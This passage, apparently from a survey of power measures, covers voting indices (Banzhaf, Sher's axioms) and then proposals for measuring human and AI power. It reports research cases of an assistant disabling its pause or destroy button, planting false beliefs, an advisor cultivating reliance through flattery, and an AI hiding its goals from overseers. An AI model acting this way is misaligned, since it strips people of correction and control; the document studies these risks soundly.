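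In the committee, a motion passes with probability ⅞ if the chair supports it and ⅛ if she opposes it. For a member, the probabilities are ⅝ and ⅜. The intervals between these probabilities have lengths ¾ for the chair and ¼ for a member, which are their Banzhaf indices. Sher proves the result for any voting probabilities, provided that people vote independently. The Banzhaf index is the special case in which everyone votes by tossing a fair coin.

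As with the faulty light switches, the axioms rank the chair's menu {⅛, ⅞} equal to a menu that lets her decide alone three-quarters of the time and gives her no say the rest of the time.

Sher presents this as an answer to anyone who asks why pivotality should count as power. Felsenthal and Machover see no need for one, since they think the Banzhaf index's probabilistic meaning justifies it directly and that earlier axioms for it added nothing. This disagreement matters little for ordinary two-candidate votes, but the axioms matter more when pivotality and influence differ, because they then favour influence.

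### Always pivotal, never in control

Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a fair coin to decide whether to vote for candidate 1 or candidate 2. Candidate 2 wins if they vote for the same candidate, and candidate 1 wins otherwise. Sher calls this the *matching pennies* election, after a children's game with the same structure.

Whatever Bob does, Ann would change the winner by changing her vote, so she is pivotal with probability 1, the highest possible value. But each candidate wins with probability ½ whichever way she votes, so her menu contains a single lottery. She therefore has no influence, and the symmetry order gives her the lowest possible rank.

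The rule isn't monotonic, because a vote for one candidate sometimes helps the other. Let z again be the probability that Ann's vote makes her candidate win, and let w be the probability that it makes the other candidate win. Her pivotality is z + w, because her vote makes a difference in both cases. Her influence is |z − w|, because the two effects offset each other. Influence can never exceed pivotality, and the two are equal only if z or w is zero. In matching pennies, z and w are both ½, so Ann's pivotality is 1 and her influence is 0.

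Ann does not know Bob's vote. If she could see it before casting her own, she could make either candidate win. If she knew only that he votes for candidate 1 nine times in ten, her influence would be 0.8. Her pivotality would be 1 in every case. Pivotality thus measures the control a voter would have if she knew how everyone else had voted.

The program with one attempt at a server's password is in a similar position. It is certain to be pivotal even before it learns the password, since one string would let it in and the others would not. Pivotality would therefore not reflect the jump in its influence when it learned the password.

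### Three candidates

No one would adopt a non-monotonic rule for two candidates, but with three or more candidates the gap between pivotality and control appears in ordinary elections too.

To compare the two, Sher first extends pivotality, because a voter may now be able to choose among two, three or more possible winners. For each number k, he takes the probability that the other votes leave her able to elect any one of exactly k candidates. The *pivotality lottery* gives her a free choice among k candidates with that probability, and he defines the value of her pivotality as the value of this lottery. By neutrality and independence, that value doesn't depend on which k candidates she can choose among.

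In Sher's example, Ann votes in a three-candidate plurality election, in which the candidate with the most votes wins. For each pair of candidates, there is a 0.1 probability that the other votes leave them tied for first. Otherwise her vote makes no difference. In the pivotality lottery, someone tells her which two candidates have tied and lets her pick the winner. The table compares the election with the lottery, assuming she prefers candidate 1 to 2 and 2 to 3.

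| Result of the other votes | Probability | Winner if Ann votes for 1 | Winner if Ann picks after learning the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 tie | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 tie | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 tie | 0.1 | 2 or 3, at random | 2 |
| Ann can't change the winner | 0.7 | the same in both cases | the same in both cases |

The difference is in the third row, where Ann counts as pivotal because her vote could have elected either candidate 2 or candidate 3. But she voted for candidate 1, so the result is the same as if she had stayed at home. If she voted for another candidate, the same problem would occur in a different row.

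Suppose each candidate is equally likely to win when Ann can't change the winner. Voting for candidate 1 then gives the lottery (0.433, 0.283, 0.283), while picking after the tie gives (0.433, 0.333, 0.233). Ann's favourite is equally likely to win either way, but candidate 3 is more likely to win when she has to vote first. The lotteries she can produce by voting form a triangle inside the hexagon of lotteries she could produce by picking last. Every neutral judge therefore ranks picking last at least as high, and some rank it higher.

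Ann would also get the same triangle if she had a 15 per cent chance of choosing freely among all three candidates and the winner were otherwise random. So although her pivotality is 30 per cent, her vote is worth no more than a 15 per cent chance of being dictator.

Sher proves that the pivotality lottery always gives a voter at least as much control as her actual vote, so pivotality is an upper bound. If every combination of votes by the other voters has some chance of occurring, the two levels of control are equal only when the rule satisfies a demanding form of monotonicity for her. Suppose voters rank the candidates and c wins. If she changes her ranking but keeps c above every candidate it was above before, c must still win. Plurality voting fails this test. Suppose she ranks the candidates 1, 3, 2, and candidate 2 wins a random draw after tying with 3 for first place. If she swaps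 1 and 3, her vote breaks the tie and 3 wins. Candidate 2 is last in both of her rankings, so the test requires it to still win.

### Why not everyone can vote last

For rules without a random element, this demanding kind of monotonicity is equivalent to strategy-proofness, as Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1977. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking, however the others have voted. Suppose that whenever Ann was pivotal, a rule elected the candidate she ranked highest among those she could have elected. She would benefit from being pivotal as fully as if she had voted last, so she would never have a reason to lie.

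A rule that gave every voter this benefit would have to be strategy-proof for all of them. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, from the 1970s, shows that a rule with no random element and at least three possible winners is strategy-proof only if one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners is always elected. So under any such rule without a dictator, pivotality overstates at least one voter's control, provided that every combination of votes has some chance of occurring. Sher finds it striking that a theorem about incentives limits power, since his model doesn't assume that voters have preferences.

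Rules with a random element can avoid this problem. If the voters draw lots to choose a dictator, the winner knows that her choice decides the outcome, and no voter's pivotality is wasted.

Pivotality overstates control, and it can also rank elections in the wrong order. Ann's plurality vote is pivotal 30 per cent of the time. Another arrangement gives her a choice between two candidates with probability 0.1, a choice among all three with probability 0.1, and otherwise a random winner. She is then pivotal only 20 per cent of the time, and her pivotality is also lower by Sher's extended definition. Yet the second arrangement gives her more control, because she knows which candidates she is choosing between. Sher proves that such a reversal is possible whenever the voting rule isn't monotonic for the voter.

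### Making a candidate win and stopping one

To examine whether adding a third candidate to the ballot gives voters more power, Sher compares plurality voting among three candidates with *random majority voting*, in which everyone ranks the three, a random draw selects two, and the one ranked higher by a majority wins. Random majority voting gives a voter exactly as much control as an ordinary majority vote between two fixed candidates, because both are monotonic and the voter is pivotal equally often in both.

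With seven voters, six of whom vote at random, Sher's formulas give the seventh the following chances:

| | Plurality, three candidates | Random majority |
|---|---|---|
| She is pivotal | 0.453 | 0.313 |
| A candidate she wants to elect wins | 0.525 | 0.438 |
| A candidate she wants to stop loses | 0.763 | 0.771 |

A voter's pivotality is much higher under plurality than under random majority voting. But the symmetry order doesn't rank the two elections, because plurality gives her more power to make a candidate win and random majority voting gives her more power to stop one from winning. To stop candidate 3 under plurality, she has to vote for either candidate 1 or candidate 2, and she may choose the one who isn't in contention. Under random majority voting, she can put candidate 3 last, and her vote then counts against him whenever the draw includes him. Sher finds the same pattern in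 every electorate he considers, with up to 10,000 other voters.

Neither advantage depends on which candidate the voter wants to elect or stop, so each is what Sher calls an *impartial justification* for preferring one election to the other. Such justifications keep the symmetry order from ranking the two elections.

### Whether preferences belong in the measure

The Banzhaf index assumes that the other voters decide by tossing coins, which real voters don't do. Felsenthal and Machover defend the assumption for one purpose, designing constitutions. Governments and their alliances change, so a voting rule shouldn't depend on who agrees with whom today. They call the power a voter gets from the rule alone her *a priori* power. Her *actual* power also depends on what the other voters want, and Felsenthal and Machover think it should be measured by adding that information to the same model.

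Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt represent policies as points in space and measure a player's power by how much closer the results come to her preferred point than to that of a player with no vote. Felsenthal and Machover show that if all the preferences, the proposal and the status quo are random and the space is symmetrical, this measure is just the Banzhaf index multiplied by a constant.

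The proof uses Penrose's theorem that a voter gets the result she voted for with probability (1 + β)/2, where β is her Banzhaf index. She gets it whenever she is pivotal and half the time otherwise. The committee's chair, whose index is ¾, gets her way with probability ⅞, and someone without a vote does so with probability ½. If there are only two possible policies, one unit apart, the outcome is on average ⅛ of a unit from what the chair wants and ½ a unit from what the person without a vote wants. The chair's average distance is smaller by three quarters, which equals her Banzhaf index.

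Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler rejected the idea of a preference-based power index in 2005. Napel and Widgrén report and answer their argument in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005). Braham and Holler see power as an ability, like the solubility of salt, which salt has whether or not anyone puts it in water. In their view, a player's power consists of the strategies that the rules give her, so a measure of it should ignore her preferences.

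Napel and Widgrén agree that power concerns outcomes rather than the utility someone gets from them. But they argue that what a player can bring about depends on what other players do, which depends on what those players want and what they expect of her. Their example is the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi, whose oil money could buy more or less depending on what other governments thought he would do with imported chemicals and machine parts. When he appeared to change his mind, those governments responded, and their response changed what he could bring about.

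Napel and Widgrén also doubt that one can separate inability from unwillingness. Braham and Holler would say that a claustrophobic person can't take the lift, while someone who prefers the stairs for exercise can but won't. Napel and Widgrén object that there is no clear boundary between strong dislike and phobia. And solubility comes in degrees, so even if power is an ability, measuring it means deciding how much weight to give different circumstances. They would give no weight to circumstances that could never arise among players who act strategically.

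The argument about the lift is the weaker one. If unwillingness reduced power, a loyal citizen who would never criticise the government would lose no power when it banned criticism. The argument about other people's responses is harder to answer, and it shows that "what an agent could do" is ambiguous. The phrase can refer to what would happen if the agent changed its action while everyone else still expected the old one, or if its preferences changed and the others found out. Gaddafi might have been able to make weapons from chemicals that other governments sold him for peaceful use, but only if those governments did not expect him to.

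Napel and Widgrén think that assuming such surprises is often a mistake, though they allow it in some settings. But an observer needs to consider them when an AI system may be hiding its goals. The relevant menu is what the system could do while people around it still believe it is harmless, which may be much larger than the menu it would have if they knew its goals.

### Varying only the agent's own preferences

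Basteck and Lojkine take a position between these two. They hold the other agents' actual preferences fixed, as Napel and Widgrén would want, and vary only the preferences of the agent whose power they are measuring. Her menu is the set of outcomes that result as her preferences vary. Her actual preferences do not affect the menu, so the measure still concerns what she could do rather than what she will do.

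They restrict the method to strategy-proof rules, which removes the ambiguity about surprise. Under such a rule, the others do best to report their preferences truthfully whatever they expect of her, so it doesn't matter whether they know that her preferences have changed. The restriction also removes the gap between pivotality and control, because a strategy-proof rule always gives her the best outcome on her menu.

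In a two-candidate vote, a voter's menu has two outcomes if she is pivotal and one if she isn't, so its average size is 1 plus the probability that she is pivotal. That probability is her Banzhaf index under one of Straffin's two assumptions about the other voters, and her Shapley–Shubik index under the other. More generally, suppose there are m outcomes and she is equally likely to rank them in any order, whatever the others prefer. A menu with s outcomes then includes her favourite with probability s/m, so the average size of her menu is m times the probability that she gets her favourite. For example, the committee's chair has an average menu of 1¾ outcomes out of two, so she gets her favourite with probability ⅞, as Penrose's theorem also implies.

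The method also applies outside voting, for example to allocating houses. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own houses 1, 2 and 3. Under the *top trading cycles* rule, everyone points to the owner of the house they like best. Agents who form a closed loop swap houses and leave, and the rest repeat the procedure. Suppose agent 2 ranks the houses 1, 3, 2 and agent 3 ranks them 1, 2, 3.

- If agent 1 wants to keep house 1, agents 2 and 3 swap, and agent 3 gets house 2.
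- If agent 1 wants house 2, agents 1 and 2 swap, and agent 3 keeps house 3.
- If agent 1 wants house 3, agents 1 and 3 swap, and agent 3 gets house 1.

Agent 1 can choose any house for herself, and her choice also determines which of the three houses agent 3 gets. The rule can give one agent this much power over another even though it looks even-handed, since each agent has a completely free choice for some preferences of the others. A *serial dictatorship*, in which agents pick in a fixed order, limits this kind of power. Whatever the first agent chooses, each later agent ends up with one of at most two houses. But agents late in the order never get a completely free choice.

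Basteck and Lojkine prove that this conflict is unavoidable with four or more agents. They consider rules that no group can manipulate and whose outcomes can't be improved for some agents without making others worse off. No such rule can both give everyone a completely free choice in some circumstances and ensure that nobody can ever move another agent among more than two houses.

The restriction to strategy-proof rules is a serious limitation outside such settings. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, it excludes every deterministic, non-dictatorial rule for choosing among three or more candidates, unless voters' preferences are restricted. It also excludes most markets and negotiations, where people act on what they expect others to do. Basteck and Lojkine hope to extend the method to these cases, including the power of a monopolist, but they would first have to specify how others respond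 when the agent changes its strategy.

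## Measures that reward reliability or assume an adversary

An agent's control depends on how others respond to it, and two recent proposals model those responses in opposite ways. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) uses a model that predicts how everyone will behave. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) assumes that the other party will respond in the worst possible way. Both measures were designed for the power of people who deal with an AI system, so we also have to ask whether they still work when applied to the system itself.

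Neither proposal requires knowing what the person wants. But Heitzig and Potham drop Sher's independence axiom so that reliable control counts for more, and Oberman drops averaging over what others might do.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham want an AI assistant to protect and increase people's power instead of pursuing an ordinary reward. They consider empowerment a poor target because the capacity to transmit information has no clear connection to achieving goals.

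In their work, a goal is a set of states in which the person has what she wants, such as "the parcel is in A" or "the parcel is in A or B". Her *goal-attainment capability* C(s, g) is how well she can attain goal g from state s. It is 1 if s already satisfies the goal and 0 if everything has ended without satisfying it. Otherwise

C(s, g) = γ · E[C(s′, g)],

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over what happens if she pursues g and everyone else behaves as the model predicts. C is therefore a discounted probability of success. If γ is 0.9 and she has a 0.8 chance of getting the parcel to A in two steps, her capability for that goal is 0.9² × 0.8, or about 0.65.

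Unlike POWER, this measure allows for mistakes, habits and wrong expectations. In the 2025 paper, the person acts as if the assistant might take the worst action it hasn't ruled out, although C uses what the assistant will actually do. Heitzig and Potham say they include this caution for the incentive it creates, not for realism. An unlabelled button is useless to such a person even if the assistant plans to respond helpfully, so the assistant increases her power by labelling the button and committing to the label.

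Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, then ask how to combine a person's capabilities for all her possible goals into one number. They propose these axioms:

- *Neutrality*: power depends on how many goals she can attain to each degree, not on which goals they are.
- *Continuity*: small changes in capability don't make power jump, and a higher capability for any goal means more power.
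- *Independence*: if a goal is equally attainable in two situations, its capability doesn't affect which situation gives more power.
- *Unreachable goal invariance*: adding a goal she has no chance of attaining changes nothing.
- *Reliability preference*: power rises if a more attainable goal gains exactly as much capability as a less attainable one loses. Capabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 are better than 0.6 and 0.4.
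- *Delay invariance*: multiplying every capability by the same factor, as an extra step of delay would, doesn't change how situations rank.

Independence here is about goals, whereas Sher's axiom of the same name is about mixing menus.

The first four axioms imply that power increases with a sum Σ f(C) over goals, where C is the agent's capability for a goal, f(C) is that goal's contribution, and f(0) = 0. Reliability preference makes f convex, so each further bit of capability adds more than the last. Delay invariance then requires f(C) = Cᶻ, up to a constant factor, with z > 1. Multiplying all capabilities by b multiplies every sum by bᶻ, which leaves their order unchanged.

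A seventh axiom covers a person who plays two unrelated games at once, with each of her goals combining a goal from one game with a goal from the other. It requires her power to be the sum of her power in the two games. Since the sums multiply, power must be a logarithm:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)ᶻ.

A person who is certain to attain whichever of k separate goals she chooses scores log₂ k bits, the same as under empowerment.

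### Why the exponent is 2

A *bandit* problem is a single choice among levers, each with its own chances of various outcomes. Suppose there are four rooms, and being in each room is a possible goal. One robot has keys to A and B. Another has two levers. One lever sends it to A or B with equal chances, and the other sends it to C or D with equal chances.

With an exponent of 1, the keys score 1 + 1 = 2 and the levers score 4 × ½ = 2, so both give 1 bit. With an exponent of 2, the keys still score 2, but the levers score 4 × ¼ = 1, or 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham want this result because they think a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses.

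Any exponent above 1 would put the keys ahead. The argument for exactly 2 compares three situations with k outcomes, each of which is a separate goal:

- If the agent can choose any outcome with certainty, it has log₂ k bits.
- If the same outcome happens whatever it does, it has 0 bits.
- If every outcome has probability 1/k whatever it does, it has (1 − z) · log₂ k bits.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that the agent is all-powerful in the first case, that neither the agent nor nature has any power in the second, and that nature is all-powerful in the third. For nature's complete power to be as far below zero as the agent's is above it, the exponent z must be 2. They add that this value gives the measure a simple relationship to empowerment and to a standard kind of entropy. These are reasons of mathematical convenience, and someone who accepts all the axioms could still choose 1.5 or 3.

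### What the assistant does

The 2025 paper includes a simulation on a small grid, where a person wants to reach a square behind a locked door that she can't open. The assistant doesn't know which square she wants to reach, so it treats every open square as a possible goal. It learns by trial and error, rewarded only for her power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

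This is encouraging evidence that an assistant can be useful without guessing what someone wants. But it doesn't support the exponent, because the other measures would also reward opening the door, which lets the person reach more cells.

The 2026 paper also derives the assistant's behaviour in several other situations, including choosing how many options to offer a person. Suppose that with k options she picks the one she wants with probability eᵝ/(eᵝ + k − 1), where β measures how reliably she chooses. If β and the measure's exponent are both 2, she has 0.63 bits of power with two options, 1.09 with six and 0.65 with twenty, so the assistant would offer her about six.

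The assistant also asks for confirmation. If the person gives the wrong order one time in ten and γ is 0.99, obeying at once gives her a capability of 0.89 for whichever task she wants done. Asking her to confirm, and starting again if her answers differ, raises it to 0.96. Asking her to confirm twice lowers it slightly because of the extra delay.

In a less reassuring calculation, the assistant can disable a pause button, a destroy button, or both. The person has 100 bits of power with the assistant's help and 90 without it. A working pause button gives her one more bit, since she can choose whether to use it, but she loses ten while the assistant is paused. If there is a real chance that she will press the destroy button, the assistant disables it. It also disables the pause button if the probability of a pause at each step is above about 1/11.

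Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the assistant might sometimes refuse to be paused or destroyed. They also expect it might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them coordinate. An inaccurate but convenient model of the world could also lead it into wishful thinking. The list of goals can distort the measure because some goals come in many more variations than others. They call for independent attempts to find failures in the whole approach.

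The assistant might also gain more power for itself than it gives to people. For example, it might do research and share results that only it can understand. Its objective measures only human power, so it leaves out the assistant's own gain. Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether this gain would be a problem if people's power also grew.

### Reliability without a special axiom

Sher's axioms already explain why keys are better than levers. With an exponent of 1, single outcomes as goals and an agent that makes no mistakes, the sum in the formula is proportional to the menu's value for a neutral judge who will want exactly one outcome. This judge is indifferent between the keys and the levers. But a neutral judge who will be satisfied with either of two rooms prefers the keys. The keys fail only if her two rooms are C and D, so they succeed with probability 5/6, compared with 2/3 for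 the levers.

No neutral judge prefers the levers. Let a judge's utilities for the rooms, from best to worst, be u₁, u₂, u₃ and u₄. Averaged over all ways of assigning these utilities to rooms, the keys are worth more than the levers by one sixth of the smaller of u₁ − u₃ and u₂ − u₄. This difference is never negative, so the symmetry order ranks the keys higher without any exponent. Heitzig and Potham's example therefore shows a limitation of one neutral judge, not of the independence axiom.

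An exponent of 2 also has the drawback of violating Sher's independence axiom, which requires two situations that rank equal to remain equal when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. A light that is always on and a light that is always off both give their owner 0 bits. If each is mixed half-and-half with a light that is always on, the first mixture is still always on and gives 0 bits, but the second is a coin toss and gives log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit.

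The measure can even rank having no choice above having one. A switch that produces the desired light 60 per cent of the time scores 2 × 0.6² = 0.72, or −0.47 bits, which is less than the 0 bits for a stuck light. An assistant with this objective would break the light rather than leave its owner with the faulty switch. Heitzig and Potham deliberately reward the assistant for reducing uncertainty, which does help people plan, but a stuck light, though more predictable, gives its owner no control.

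Their point about long menus is easier to reconcile with the flexibility axioms. Adding options reduces the person's power, which seems to violate monotonicity, but the axiom doesn't apply if we treat her mistakes as part of what each choice yields. Going from six options to twenty then replaces six fairly reliable lotteries with twenty unreliable ones, so the new menu doesn't contain the old one.

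Measuring an AI system's own power with this formula requires knowing what the system would do under each of many goals. An observer could estimate this by instructing the system to pursue different goals and recording how often it succeeds, though the estimate is valid only if the system tries. This would measure the system's real abilities, whereas POWER assumes perfect optimisation.

The preference for reliability is a worse fit for this purpose. Suppose a system has a 3 per cent chance of being able to choose any of a thousand outcomes, and otherwise one fixed outcome occurs. With an exponent of 2, it scores 1 + 999 × 0.03² ≈ 1.9, or 0.93 bits. A second system that can reliably choose between two of the outcomes scores 1 bit. Someone monitoring AI systems would surely not want an alarm that treated the second system as more powerful. Neutral judges disagree about this pair, so the symmetry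 order leaves it unranked.

### The value a person can guarantee

Oberman considers an AI that can only give advice. People may come to rely on it, even though their freedom to ignore it might make the system seem safe. He wants to measure the power they lose without assuming a probability distribution over goals, an assumption he regards as the weak point of the theorems about POWER.

He starts with the set of futures an agent can induce, which he calls the *feasible set*. For each policy, it contains the share of the agent's total discounted visits that goes to each pair of state and action. One position gives at least as much power as another if its feasible set contains the other's, or equivalently if the agent could do at least as well from the first position as from the second under every goal.

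All judges who value flexibility share this ranking before we add neutrality, but it leaves many pairs unranked. In Oberman's example, a wealthy person can't leave home and a poor person can travel, so each can do things the other can't.

When another party also affects what happens, choosing a policy no longer determines the future. Oberman therefore uses the value a person can guarantee:

W(u) = max over π of [min over σ of V(u; π, σ)],

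where u is a goal, π is the person's policy, σ is the advisor's way of choosing messages, and V is the total discounted value that results. Her power is the whole list of guaranteed values, one for each goal. It declines if some of these values fall and none rises.

Let ε be the fraction of the time she does what the advisor recommends, regardless of what she had intended. Suppose each day she chooses between a difficult task A, worth 1 to her, and an easy task B, worth 0. If ε is 0.3, an advisor that always recommends B reduces her expected value to 0.7 a day, so 0.7 is the most she can guarantee. If the advisor always recommends A, she gets 1 a day, but her guarantee is still 0.7.

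Oberman's minimum follows the republican idea of freedom as *non-domination*, associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this view, a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if they never do. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The minimum makes this idea numerical by counting everything the advisor could recommend, including recommendations it never makes.

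### How an advisor gains influence

Oberman's main results concern what happens when ε changes over time. In his model, it changes from one round to the next according to

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) · εₜ + η · (1 − εₜ),

where δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how strongly the latest message encourages it. Flattery might have a high η, while a plain answer has an η of 0. Oberman proves that greater reliance never increases the value a person can guarantee for any goal, as long as the advisor is able to recommend anything she could have done herself.

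If the advisor's reward is the person's approval, which increases with her reliance, then encouraging reliance gives up some approval now for more later. In Oberman's example, a message that encourages reliance lowers immediate approval by 0.1 and initially raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade during a session, and γ is 0.95.

In a session of 15 rounds, encouraging reliance in the first round brings in

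0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097,

which doesn't cover the cost. A sixteenth round raises the total to 0.102, so the investment pays. The best advisor for this reward never encourages reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16. If the relationship has no end, it does so for the first 64 rounds and then stops. By then ε is about 0.47, and the person can guarantee only 0.53 a round.

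A safety check at deployment wouldn't prevent this, even if it correctly found that ε was zero. As γ approaches 1, the final value of ε does too, so no bound based only on the initial value rules out a nearly complete loss. Oberman also shows that a fixed cap on ε limits how much of her guarantee the person can lose, and that resetting the advisor's memory often enough removes its incentive to encourage reliance. Neither safeguard reverses changes the advisor has already made in the world.

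These theorems apply to a simple model, and Oberman calls its equation for reliance a caricature. In the model, the person either obeys the advice or does what she would have done without it. She can't infer from a recommended detour that there is traffic ahead and then choose a third route. It is an open question whether greater reliance would also steadily reduce the guarantee of someone who draws such inferences from advice.

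### Worst cases and averages

The best reason to use the worst case is that the other party may be hiding what it will do. Suppose an advisor gives good advice until people depend on it. If we estimate its behaviour from its record, we will measure those people as having full control until its behaviour changes. A worst-case measure gives some warning, because the outcome people can guarantee for themselves gets worse as their dependence grows.

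A defender of the flexibility axioms can reply that pessimistic assumptions should be part of the description of the other party. If we expect the advisor always to recommend B, a person with an ε of 0.3 can make the probability of A either 0 or 0.7, which is an ordinary menu that gives her an influence of 0.7. Oberman's definition is more pessimistic because it takes the minimum separately for each goal, so whichever option she wants, the advisor recommends the other. No single advisor whose recommendation doesn't depend on her goal is the worst case for both goals.

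Measuring only the worst case also hides large differences in control. In the committee with a two-vote chair, the three members can together pass or block any motion against the chair's wishes, so she can't guarantee any outcome. No single member can either. On this measure, all four are as powerless as Luxembourg was, even though the chair has a Banzhaf index of ¾ and each member has one of ¼.

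For the same reason, the measure would underestimate the control held by an AI system on a company network. If the administrators could disconnect the system at any moment, it could guarantee very little, even if they were unlikely to notice anything wrong.

Oberman uses a different measure for the AI's own power, and this one applies directly. It is the greatest distance the system can move the future from what would have happened without it, with the person following her usual policy. The distance is the *total variation* between the two futures, which is the largest difference in any event's probability. Over a single step it is at most ε, since the advice affects what the person does only a fraction ε of the time.

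This measure depends on the default in a way that neutral control doesn't. Suppose a light is on with probability ½ by default. One system can make the probability ¼ or ¾, and another can make it ½ or 1. Both have an influence of ½, but Oberman's measure is ¼ for the first and ½ for the second. It is also ½ for a system that can only leave the light permanently on. That system has a large effect but no choice, so it has no control under the flexibility axioms. Oberman accepts that his measure counts the capacity to do damage as power, since he is measuring a threat.

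## How the measures rank the same choices

Each measure has its own purpose, so a difference between two of them may only reflect their different purposes. We can see where they really conflict by applying them to the same small menus. None of the papers that define the measures does this, so we calculated the figures below from the definitions.

The agent in these calculations knows its menu and picks the best lottery for each goal. Rewards for POWER are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise. For Heitzig and Potham's measure, the goals are the individual outcomes, the exponent is 2 and there is no discounting. The sum inside their logarithm then adds up the square of the highest probability the agent can give each outcome, and is called *squared goal attainment* below.

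### POWER as the value of a menu

POWER was designed for long sequences of actions and neutral control for single choices, but they have the same form. For an agent that starts in state s and follows some policy, let

d(s′) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · Σ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s′),

where the sum runs over steps t = 1, 2, 3, … and so leaves out the current state. The discount weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the numbers d(s′) add up to 1 and form a lottery over states. The agent's menu M contains one such lottery for each policy. Putting this into the definition of POWER gives

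POWER(s) = E[max{R·d : d in M}],

which is the formula for the value of flexibility, with rewards in place of utilities. In Oberman's terms, POWER is the best value available in the agent's feasible set, averaged over goals.

Take the robot in room A that can step into room B but must then return. If it stays put, its lottery is (1, 0). If it goes to B whenever it can, it is there on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so B gets

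(1 − γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 1/(1 + γ),

or 0.53 when γ is 0.9. The robot's influence over where it spends its time is therefore 0.53, compared with 1 for a robot that can stay in either room and 0 for one locked in A.

With two outcomes, POWER is ½ + influence/6. The agent prefers each outcome half the time, and the two rewards differ by ⅓ on average, so each unit of influence adds ½ × ⅓ = ⅙. For the three robots, this gives 0.59, 0.67 and 0.50, the same values as the original definition.

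Suppose that relabelling the states does not change the distribution of reward functions. This is true if the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, or if exactly one state has a reward and each state is equally likely to be the one. Under such a distribution, POWER is the value that one neutral judge puts on the menu. Conversely, every neutral judge's value is POWER for some such distribution. The symmetry order therefore ranks one state at least as high as another exactly when the first has at least as much POWER under every such distribution.

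Sher's neutral judge averages over all the ways of assigning utilities, which Sher compares to choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Turner and colleagues also go through all these assignments, but count how many favour each side.

Their central condition is that the larger menu contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. Whenever this holds, the symmetry order ranks the larger menu at least as high as the smaller one. The copy gives as much control as the original, by neutrality, and the larger menu gives at least as much control as the copy, by monotonicity. The converse is false. The symmetry order can rank one menu at least as high as another without their condition holding, as the light switch example below shows.

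### Options that are certain

If an agent can choose any of k outcomes with certainty, its POWER is k/(k + 1), its empowerment is log₂ k bits and its squared goal attainment is k. All three increase with k, and the symmetry order also ranks such menus by k, so they all rank these menus the same way as Pattanaik and Xu's rule of counting the options.

The measures give different values for how much each option adds. For a robot in a building with four rooms, the table shows the share of the total gain from one key to four that the robot has reached with two keys and with three.

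| Measure | One key | Two keys | Three keys | Four keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who will want one room | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Uniform POWER | 0 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Judge who will want to avoid one room | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The judge in the last row has no use for a third key, because two already let her avoid the bad room.

These differences don't affect the ranking when every option is certain, but they matter when the agent might not get a choice at all. If a measure satisfies independence, its figure for two keys is also the chance of getting all four keys, with no choice otherwise, that is worth as much as two certain keys. Under uniform POWER, that chance is 56 per cent. It is 33 per cent for the judge who will want one room and 100 per cent for the judge who will want to avoid one.

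### Three light switches

The two faulty light switches from earlier let us compare the measures when outcomes are uncertain. Switch A works three times in four, whether the agent presses "on" or "off". With switch B, "off" always works and "on" works half the time. A third switch, C, is like B except that "on" works only two times in five. The table lists each menu as the probabilities of the light being on that the agent can choose from.

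| Measure | Switch A: {0.25, 0.75} | Switch B: {0, 0.5} | Switch C: {0, 0.4} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Uniform POWER | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.567 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Squared goal attainment | 1.125 | 1.25 | 1.16 |

The empowerment of switch C is based on the agent pressing "on" about 39 per cent of the time, which maximises the information. Squared goal attainment for C is 0.4² + 1², because the agent can bring about "on" with probability 0.4 and "off" with probability 1.

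All four measures rank B above C, which is nearly unavoidable because C's convex hull, from 0 to 0.4, lies inside B's. Oberman points out that any measure that never falls when the set of possible futures grows must rank a set at least as high as any set it contains. Two such measures can contradict each other about a pair of sets only if neither set contains the other.

For actions over time, this guarantee covers empowerment only if we compute empowerment from the same discounted visits, whereas the usual version uses the state at a single later moment. Suppose γ is ½. One robot can stay in room A forever, or spend one step there and then move to room B for good. Another can stay in A forever, or spend one step in B and then move to A for good. Both have the menu {(1, 0), (½, ½)}, and therefore the same POWER. But the first robot has zero one-step empowerment, because it will be in A after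 one step whatever it does, while the second has 1 bit, because it can choose which room it will be in.

Comparing the hulls does not rank switches A and C. Influence and POWER rank A higher, while empowerment and squared goal attainment rank C higher. Someone who is equally likely to want the light on or off gets her way 75 per cent of the time with A and 70 per cent with C.

Empowerment ranks C above A because the state of the light is better evidence of what the agent did. With C, if the light is on, the agent must have pressed "on". With A, either state of the light could follow either action. Squared goal attainment also ranks C above A, because squaring gives more weight to high probabilities. Going from A to C raises the best chance of "off" from 0.75 to 1, which adds 0.44 to the sum of squares. It lowers the best chance of "on" from 0.75 to 0.4, which subtracts 0.40.

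The exponent alone is responsible for the second of these reversals. With an exponent of 1, the sum for any two-outcome menu is exactly 1 plus the agent's influence, so it would rank the switches as neutral judges do. Heitzig and Potham prove that for a single choice by a rational agent, the logarithm of this sum is never less than empowerment. With two outcomes, therefore,

empowerment ≤ log₂(1 + influence).

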